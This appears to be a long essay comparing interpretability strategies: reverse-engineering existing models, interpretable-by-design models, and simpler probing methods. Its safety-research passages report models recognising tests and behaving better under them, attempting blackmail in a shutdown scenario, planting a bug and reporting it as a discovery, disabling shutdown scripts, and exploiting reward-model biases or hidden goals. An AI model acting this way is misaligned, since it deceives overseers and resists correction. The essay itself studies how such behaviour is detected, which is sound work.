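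The two companies did not agree on an acquisition. Goodfire's management thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese account of the same reporting. The argument for a model-agnostic tool also applies here. As part of OpenAI, Goodfire would have had one customer, and competitors such as Anthropic and Google would have been unlikely to give it access to their models.

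On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment, and will publish some of what they learn. Their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi wrote that this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

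Transluce, a non-profit, is another of the four. McAleese counted it under interpretability, but it will spend six weeks working for OpenAI, checking the quality and coverage of the company's own alignment tests. This work is neither reverse-engineering nor building interpretable models.

### What the money shows

Goodfire's funding is good evidence that investors expect organisations to pay for tools that work on existing models, but weaker evidence that reverse-engineering is the better science. A partner at Lightspeed, which led the first round, said his firm was backing Goodfire to lead a "critical layer of the AI stack", which is a prediction about the software market.

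The three rounds also shared investors, so they are not independent judgements. Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures and South Park Commons took part in all three. Menlo led the second round, and B Capital, which joined in the second, led the third. Existing investors know a company better than outsiders do, but they also have a stake in its success.

Anthropic contributed only $1 million to the second round, according to IT之家, or 2% of the total. It probably spends far more than that on its own interpretability team. Still, the contribution was Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable.

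Researchers' reputations matter too. During the talks with OpenAI, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Cammarata used to work at OpenAI. In 2024, Goodfire's seed announcement had quoted him as a leading researcher who thought the company's team was the best to turn interpretability research into practical tools. A bidder may pay a great deal for a few such researchers without having decided which research route is better.

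An explanation can also be useful to a customer without being faithful. If a tool halves hallucinations, it is worth paying for even if the researchers have misunderstood the feature they are adjusting. Guide Labs' smaller funding is similarly ambiguous. Investors may doubt that its models are understandable, or they may believe this but not want to finance a small company that has to compete with OpenAI and Google.

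## The case for concentrating on models that already exist

Customers buy tools for ordinary models because those are the models they use, and the safety case for reverse-engineering also rests on which models are in use. The systems that might deceive people or help someone build a weapon are ordinary dense models, and more capable ones arrive every few months. Reverse-engineering works on these models without developers changing how they build them, while an interpretable design reduces the danger only if developers adopt it.

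The best-known statement of this view is Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Amodei assumes that the models worth understanding are the ones companies like Anthropic already train, and argues that many more people should work on understanding them. He doesn't compare this work with building interpretable models, or argue against building them.

### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei's essay "The Urgency of Interpretability" argues that nobody can stop AI progress, but people can still influence the order in which things get built. He thinks we should understand AI models before they become overwhelmingly powerful, and that our understanding is currently behind. Because a model's mechanisms emerge in training, developers can't predict what it will do by inspecting it.

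Amodei thinks many of the risks of AI follow from not knowing how models work inside. If a model had learned to deceive people, its behaviour would be poor evidence of its honesty. Without that knowledge, it is also hard to prove that such a danger exists, so people can only argue about theory. Developers can find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trial and error. Lenders can't use these models for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain.

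He then argues that researchers can fix this. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and had begun to trace how features combine into circuits. He admits that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, so 30 million would be about 3% of the total. Anthropic had also run an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

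The long-term aim is a kind of MRI scan for AI, a check-up that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Amodei would "bet strongly" on having one between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set a goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

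These dates are hard to reconcile. A tool that reliably detects most problems sounds much like the scan, which he expected years later, and he didn't define "reliably" or "most". By his own forecast, powerful AI will probably arrive before the scan. His argument therefore depends on partial progress being useful. He says it is, because each advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems.

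Amodei wants other companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more resources into interpretability. He also invites academics to join, because much of the work doesn't need large amounts of compute, and neuroscientists, because data is much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains. He wants governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability in safety testing, but not to require them to scan their models, because the science is too immature. He supports restricting chip exports to China, partly because a lead of a year or two over China would give interpretability research more time.

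Amodei advises great caution about training production models against interpretability tools, and this advice conflicts with how Goodfire has started to use its own tools. He compares interpretability to a hidden exam that shows whether training has worked. A developer who trains a model against the exam loses that independent check.

### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

Shortly before the essay, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the original's neurons. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others, then tested it by suppressing features in the original model.

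In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the real model, the "Texas" features weakened too, while the features for naming a capital barely changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

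The researchers roughly estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so they filled the gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret. They also copied the original's attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph can't show why the model drew on one word rather than another.

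Lindsey and colleagues also make a case for starting from what training has produced instead of from a list of expected concepts. They examined a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. To their surprise, features for these biases were active in every conversation, even when the biases were irrelevant. Someone designing a concept bottleneck has to choose its concepts in advance and would probably not have included these biases. The argument is weaker against designs that don't need such a list, such as OpenAI's weight-sparse models.

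Researchers from Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend circuit-tracing research, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

### Audits before release

Anthropic first included mechanistic interpretability in a pre-release evaluation in September 2025, according to its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated that it was being tested, or refused to answer, about 13% of the time. Anthropic examined the model's internals and found that representations of "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training, according to Transformer's article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in use.

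For later audits, Anthropic developed a tool that describes activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The finished tools recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

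The most convincing result came from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. They could check this by reading the data, whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

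Claims about unspoken awareness of testing are harder to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of it in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding behaviour, where the model never mentioned being tested, and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in real conversations, and it fell when researchers made the tests more realistic. But the copy that writes the descriptions is itself a language model, so it might be describing how artificial the text looks instead of reporting what the original model had registered, which would produce the same pattern.

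Changing the activations gives better evidence. When Anthropic suppressed representations of being tested in Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, according to the system card quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic has kept using these methods on newer models, reporting in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user while representing them internally as transgressive.

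Anthropic also had an AI agent use the description tool to audit the model with the planted goal of exploiting reward models. The agent identified the goal 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data that had caused it. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools.

### Reading the words a model could say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a simpler way to read activations. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the model's final layer, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix, *J*, which gives a list of words for any activation:

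word probabilities = softmax(*U* · norm(*J* · activation))

Here *U* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model output a given word.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, replacing the unstated intermediate step produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

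Researchers also applied the lens to one of Anthropic's standard safety tests, in which a model discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then suppressed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). Suppressing those words may have disturbed other reasoning too, so 7% is not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail a real executive. But the result does show that the model originally avoided blackmail partly because it recognised the test.

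In another case, from the audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a software bug and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" where the model changed its plan and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model's text contained any word suggesting deception.

The lens covers only part of the model's computation. The directions it finds account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, and the basic version finds only concepts the model can express as a single word or word fragment. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations as it read a Spanish passage, the model named a French author when asked for a famous writer in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so that ability didn't depend on what the lens could read. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised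 bad behaviour might bypass the lens in the same way.

These findings are recent and come mostly from Anthropic's work on its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes an outside reproduction, but only of a small example on an open model.

### Reaching the largest models

A method for existing models also has to work at their size. Goodfire announced sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. In February 2026, it did the same for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion.

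The difficulty was collecting enough training data. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains that a useful autoencoder for a model this size needs activations from billions of words and word fragments. At 100 words or fragments a second, collecting activations from 3 billion would take nearly a year.

Goodfire modified the software that runs the model to save activations without slowing the model much. On ten machines with eight processors each, it can collect 3 billion activations from one layer in about six hours, while a simpler approach takes nearly a week on the same hardware. Goodfire then trained an autoencoder on the activations and used the resulting features to change the model's written reasoning while the model was producing it. Because the model is open-weight, Goodfire didn't need the developer's cooperation.

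This shows that the engineering is feasible at a trillion parameters, but not that the explanations are good. The GPT-4 dictionary described earlier left out much of what that model does, and Goodfire gives no comparable measurement for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Whether partial understanding is enough

The main objection is that partly understanding a model may never be enough to show reliably that it is safe. Much of the evidence for this comes from Lindsey and colleagues. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even in simple contexts, and they thought there was a very significant chance that their method would miss the computation that mattered for safety. They wrote that finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model was safe. Similar doubts have led Google DeepMind's interpretability team towards simpler methods.

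Amodei replies that understanding comes in degrees, and the audits support him. Researchers found the faulty training data in Opus 4.6 without understanding most of the model.

Both sides are right about different audit results. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and an audit detects 15% of hidden goals with no false alarms. If the audit finds one, the developer has learned something important. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls only from 10% to about 8.6%. With a 90% detection rate, it would fall to about 1.1%. Weak tools are therefore worth using to look for problems, but a developer can't rely on a clean result to justify releasing a model.

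Anthropic's goal for 2027 requires something closer to the second detection rate. Researchers can measure that rate by planting problems in models, but not from successful audits of real models, because nobody knows how many problems those auditors missed. However, a planted goal may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself.

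## The case for moving effort to interpretable-by-design models

Interpretable design is attractive because an auditor could read the explanation off the model itself, which would make a clean audit more reassuring. The argument for it is older than today's chatbots. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) urged researchers to build models that need no separate explanation wherever a decision could seriously harm someone, instead of trying to explain black boxes, which are models too complicated or too secret for people to follow.

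### Rudin's argument

Her first argument, which is almost purely logical, is that an explanation of a true black box must sometimes differ from it, because an explanation that always matched it could replace it. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong the other 10%, and the person relying on it doesn't know when.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly while relying on different features from the model. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so ProPublica's model could have used race as a stand-in for a more complicated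 dependence on those two.

Cynthia Rudin offered a three-rule replacement for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake.

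It may seem lucky that such a simple model exists, but Rudin thinks it is common because of the Rashomon effect. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Kurosawa film in which four people describe the same crime differently. In statistics it means that many different models fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model *f* in a class *F* whose error *L* on the training data is within a small margin *θ* of the best model's error:

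Rashomon set = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best) + *θ* }

If the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one is large, some of its members are probably simple. The proof also assumes that every complicated model has a simple one within some distance *δ*. Suppose the set contains ten non-overlapping balls of radius *δ*, each centered on a complicated model. Each ball then contains a different simple model, so the set contains at least ten simple models.

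Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, show the effect in data on loan defaults from the credit-scoring company FICO. They tried seven kinds of model, including an eight-layer neural network, and all were between 70% and 74% accurate. An algorithm took 8.1 seconds to find a decision tree that had only seven endpoints and was about 72% accurate.

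Rudin and colleagues also checked which information four of the seven models relied on, and found large differences. Scrambling the data on how much of their available credit borrowers were using raised one model's error measure by 23% and left another's unchanged. An interpretable model therefore shows a lender how it reached its prediction, but not why people default, since an equally good model might rely on different information.

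### From tables to text

The point about fidelity also applies to language models, as the error terms in Anthropic's circuit tracing show, but it is a weaker objection there because researchers who reverse-engineer a network can change part of it and see whether their explanation predicted the result. ProPublica could only compare inputs with outputs.

The Rashomon argument carries over much less well, because it depends on noise. When outcomes are partly random, a complicated model tends to fit chance patterns in its training data and do worse on new cases, so analysts switch to a simpler class of models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) found on 19 datasets that a larger share of the models in the simpler class are about equally good. Loan defaults are noisy in this way because two borrowers with identical records can behave differently.

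Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, puts language and vision in the opposite category. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so the right label isn't random. She accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate these problems, and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. This concession removes the main theoretical reason to expect that a readable language model exists.

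Her category doesn't fit language models perfectly. The next word after "she ordered a cup of" could be "tea" or "coffee", so predicting it is noisy by her definition. But noise favours simple models only if it makes complicated ones overfit, and with trillions of words to train on, developers have mostly found that larger models predict better. A bigger problem is that the proof also assumes a simpler class of models can approximate the complicated one. Short decision trees can approximate long ones, but nobody knows of a simple class of models that comes close to a good language model. Many equally good language models may exist, and some may be easier to read than others, but the theory doesn't show that any are easy to read.

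For images and text, Rudin's case rests on building readable parts into neural networks. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write this as a training problem:

minimise: average error + *C* × interpretability penalty

The constant *C* sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for readability. Proponents claim that interpretable networks need not lose accuracy, citing evidence from vision. One network identifies a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with typical examples it picked from the training photographs, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. That is encouraging for tasks with a fixed list of answers, but a chatbot has no such list, and recent work in the Rashomon tradition still mostly does not address this problem. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) uses a language model to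 write explanations of predictions such as which customers will leave, but its method takes tables as input and excludes free text.

### Guide Labs' conditions for a faithful explanation

Guide Labs makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on simple models existing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical paper, argues that nothing in ordinary training ensures that an explanation of the model is valid. A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information without showing that the model uses it. Blanking out a word to see whether it mattered may only show how the model reacts to blanks, which were not in its training data.

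The paper also uses the Rashomon effect to argue against reverse-engineering. Two networks can be equally accurate and work quite differently inside, so even a perfect explanation describes only the one that training happened to produce. This objection seems weak for safety, because an auditor wants to know about the network a company is about to release, not the ones it might have trained instead. The objection matters more to a customer who needs explanations to stay comparable each time the company retrains its model.

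Madsen and colleagues want a user to be able to ask which parts of the input mattered, which concepts were responsible, and which training passages resemble the output. For concepts, their model computes its score for each possible next word as a sum:

score = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + remainder

They call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of explanation and a given set of edits, if its training ensures five conditions:

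- Nativeness: the things that the explanation refers to are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts how much an edit will change the score before anyone makes the edit. The predicted and actual changes may differ by at most a stated tolerance, *ξ*.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for edits of this kind, so its response isn't a reaction to something unfamiliar.
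- Interpretation: the label that people see accurately describes what the concept encodes.
- Coverage: the concepts or other named parts account for at least a stated share, *ζ*, of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

A concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender could meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth. It would affect the output exactly as predicted, but its label would mislead people about what it represents.

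Guide Labs changed each stage of training to meet these conditions. It had a language model attach about 500 million descriptive tags to 44 million passages, merged the tags into some 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to label the rest of the text with them. It put a concept layer just before the main model's output. The concepts' contributions to the next word's score are added together, so the effect of editing one is known exactly. The main model is trained to fill in hidden words, so it learns to treat a blank as missing information. Extra penalties keep the concepts close to their labels and prevent predictions from depending mostly on the remainder.

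The conditions are useful because they specify what an explanation must get right, and each can be tested. They are also easier to meet than "inherently interpretable" suggests, because the developer chooses *ξ* and *ζ*, so the standard can be strict or lenient. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that people can understand the whole model. In Steerling-8B, the concept module holds 4% of the parameters, and nearly all the rest are in an ordinary network that determines which concepts apply. A user can see that a concept contributed to a word but not how the model arrived at the concept, as with the bone spurs in the x-ray model.

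According to Adebayo, the model also learned about 100,000 concepts that had no labels in advance, three times as many as the labelled ones. Researchers have to work out afterwards what these mean, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If the model developed a hidden goal, it might well show up among these concepts or in the remainder, because nobody would have labelled it beforehand.

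### Other designs for language models

Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck model with extra channels for whatever its named concepts miss. At 8 billion parameters, it is the largest such model that Madsen and colleagues discuss. Other bottleneck models learn their concepts without labels, which avoids the need for annotation but doesn't guarantee that people will recognise the concepts.

Backpack models give each word in the vocabulary several fixed lists of numbers, roughly one per sense, and predict the next word from a weighted sum of the senses of the words so far. Editing one sense can change how the model uses that word everywhere. Backpack models have stayed substantially smaller than Steerling-8B, however, and a weighted sum may be too simple for language because words often change each other's meaning.

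Sparse expert models divide part of the network into many small networks, called experts, and send each word through only a few. Developers normally do this to save compute, so an expert need not correspond to any topic a person would recognise. A design called MONET instead creates hundreds of thousands of tiny experts, so that each can specialise narrowly. The survey by Gao and colleagues lists MONET among designs tested only at small or moderate scale. With so many experts, some can easily end up overused and others neglected during training.

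Other researchers alter the activation function, the rule that determines how strongly a neuron responds to its input. One option sets weak responses to zero, which leaves fewer active neurons to examine. B-cos networks change the calculation before that step, so that a neuron responds strongly only if the input closely matches its weights. Researchers have converted existing language models to this form by fine-tuning them instead of training new ones from scratch. Gated units multiply each signal by a learned number that can suppress it. They have been used at a larger scale than any other design here because many mainstream language models already include them. Those models are still opaque, so a change that makes models slightly easier to read can be widely adopted without making them understandable.

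Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace the single weight on each connection with a learned curve. People can plot the curves and sometimes simplify a whole network into a formula. Gao and colleagues describe no language model built this way. They cite a critical assessment which found that these networks often become slow, unstable and less accurate than ordinary ones as they grow.

The survey's introduction says that large models can be interpretable and still perform competitively, but its section on open problems is more cautious. Researchers have tested most of the designs only on a small or moderate scale, and they have no agreed way to measure how interpretable the results are. They often count active units instead, but having few active units doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the network.

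### Whether the thin record counts against the route

None of these designs has produced a language model that is both interpretable and competitive with the best. After instruction training, Steerling-8B averages 33.6% on six standard tests, compared with 55.4% for Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. The argument for moving effort anyway is that results are limited because so few people have tried. Someone could accept this argument while doubting both Rudin's claim and Guide Labs'.

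Guide Labs' paper has nine authors. Even if all nine worked on it full time, the 118 people McAleese counts in reverse-engineering would outnumber them 13 to 1. The company had announced $9.3 million of funding, which had to cover a labelled dataset, a new architecture and a trained model. Its failure to match Meta on that budget is very weak evidence of what the design could do with more.

People may also not try because they assume they would fail. Rudin complains that many researchers have given up on interpretable models because they believe in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and that their training covers deep learning but not the alternatives. The FICO data came from a 2018 competition whose organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead submitted an interpretable model, which was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize.

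Breiman made a similar mistake in 2001, when he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. According to Rudin, he was grading CART, a 1984 method that builds a tree by rules of thumb, rather than decision trees in general. Newer algorithms search for the best small tree, and on many tabular datasets they find one that matches the accuracy of far more complicated models.

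But neglect alone is not a reason to invest, because an extra researcher achieves more in a neglected area only if there is something to find. An area may have few researchers because those who looked into it closely thought it wouldn't work. Open Philanthropy came close to saying this when it warned applicants that transparent architectures were more appealing than tractable.

The historical reply is that researchers have not neglected this area. Criminologists used hand-made scoring systems in 1928, programmers built expert systems from logical rules in the 1970s, and Rudin dates research on interpretable machine learning to the early 1990s at the latest. In that time, nobody produced an interpretable general-purpose model that could compete with an opaque one.

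People who make this reply count the whole field's effort but judge it by a goal that hardly anyone in the field was pursuing. Most of the work Rudin describes aimed to predict one outcome from a table, and it often succeeded. Competitive general-purpose language models of any kind are only a few years old. Advocates make the opposite mistake when they treat a seven-endpoint decision tree that predicts loan defaults as evidence that an interpretable chatbot could soon be built.

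The history is fair evidence against a general language model simple enough for a person to follow in full, since rules and sparse linear models were available long before deep learning and neural networks still overtook them on text. It is much weaker evidence against neural networks with a readable layer or very few connections, which give up complete readability to keep most of the network's flexibility. Researchers have tried these at scale only recently and in a handful of projects. That is a good reason to fund several more attempts with budgets well above Guide Labs', but not yet to move most reverse-engineering researchers to this work.

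## The case for simpler methods over either route

Researchers who give up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks can use simple tools that answer one question about a model at a time, some of which don't require looking inside it, instead of building interpretable networks. Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind shifted toward this approach during 2025, after a much simpler method beat sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a practical task.

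### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly trying to make them reconstruct a model's activations more accurately, without knowing whether this made them more useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team published a test of SAEs on detecting harmful user requests, even when the prompt contains a jailbreak. This task matters to people with no interest in interpretability.

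They used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models. The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation at one layer, *a*, by a weight, *w*, and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + constant

An ordinary probe uses all the activations and learns its weights from labelled examples. An SAE probe learns its weights the same way but uses only the strengths of a few SAE features. Smith and colleagues expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features, such as "danger" or "violence", is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

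The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and checked on 1,014 similar ones. The more important test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of these prompts placed harmful text inside an innocent request, such as an instruction to repeat the text in capitals.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on both sets of familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

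The SAEs also lost relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the original ones, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

SAEs had little room to improve on 0.999 in this task. They had also helped improve the probes' training data. An SAE feature for question marks revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so the researchers removed this and other accidental differences before training the probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks.

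Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other results agreed with it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative. The two projects were not fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

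A later test suggests why better reconstruction had not led to better tools. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

SAEs do better when researchers don't know what they are looking for, as with the question marks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains most of the conflict between the positive and negative results. Nanda draws the same distinction in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Some of the negative results are also in dispute. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply paper claiming that SAEs can beat simple methods at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting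 its activations.

The DeepMind team cut back its work on SAEs and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. Its linear probe was successful, but it detected harmful requests from users, not harmful intentions in the model, and did not explain how the model recognised those requests. In a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda said that people had not yet had much chance to try to fool such probes in real use.

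### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls the field's progress towards that goal disappointing. SAEs still made large errors, and when researchers switched off one part of a model, other parts often took over, as in the GPT-2 small names task. The team now follows three rules.

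The first rule is to choose problems that matter for the safety of very powerful AI and suit the skills of interpretability researchers. One such problem is models' awareness of being tested. Researchers can't study future models directly, so the second rule is to measure progress on a proxy task, a test on today's models that should track the real goal. One example is finding a planted fault, as in Anthropic's exercise. Proxy tasks can mislead, though. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score well on a test but miss a model that deceives strategically.

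The team still lets researchers follow their curiosity, but for a limited time, ideally about two weeks. They then look for a task that shows whether they have found something real. If they can't find one, they usually move on.

The third rule is to try the simplest method first. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model showed no misaligned behaviour in the tests until researchers subtracted a direction representing "this is a test" from its activations, which raised the rate to about 8%. They found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the direction could also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, which would inflate the 8%, but doubts that it does.

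Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Palisade Research gave models easy maths problems and warned them that they would be shut down before finishing. Some models disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan read one model's written reasoning and found that it seemed to think it still had to finish the problems. When he told it that allowing the shutdown was more important, it stopped resisting, Nanda told 80,000 Hours. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after a similar clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

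Nanda said in the interview that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal". He did not want people to scale the field down massively. He wanted a portfolio with some low-risk work on practical tools, some study of why models behave as they do, and some ambitious reverse-engineering. He no longer expected any method to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because the deception could be in a part of the model that researchers still don't understand.

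The Google DeepMind team discusses interpretable-by-design models in one sentence, reporting some progress but "no signs that the techniques will become cheap enough" for frontier models. The team gives no cost figures, so this is informed opinion rather than a measured result.

### The argument from complexity

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in May 2025, is much more pessimistic about reverse-engineering. It argues that AI models are complex systems and that people understand such systems through large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do with the weather, without tracking every molecule.

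The commentary also argues that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the reduction is at least a billion to one. If such a short description captured everything the model does, developers probably wouldn't have needed such a large model.

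This is a good argument against expecting anyone to understand a whole model, but a weak one against explaining a particular behaviour. A short explanation, that the model thought it still had to finish the maths problems, was enough for Rajamanoharan to work out how to stop the behaviour. The argument also applies to interpretable-by-design models. A readable chatbot as capable as today's best would have to contain a similar amount of detail, so its designers could make each part easier to inspect, but the whole would still be long.

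AI Frontiers then lists research that it thinks produced excitement but little lasting value:

- Feature visualisation, from 2015, generates images that strongly activate a neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, and the images are often hard to interpret.
- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a decision, failed a randomisation test like the one Adebayo describes.
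- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, a language model. The pattern vanished when they used a different dataset.
- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task. The parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
- SAEs lost to a simple baseline in DeepMind's test of harmful intent.

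From this record, the commentary concludes that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". The list is somewhat unfair to reverse-engineering. It counts the failure of saliency maps, which are a different kind of explanation, and it leaves out Anthropic's planted-fault exercise, which Amodei had described a month earlier. In August, Christopher Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories was "rising fast". The Chinchilla result is harder to dismiss, because months of work on one narrow task produced only a partial explanation.

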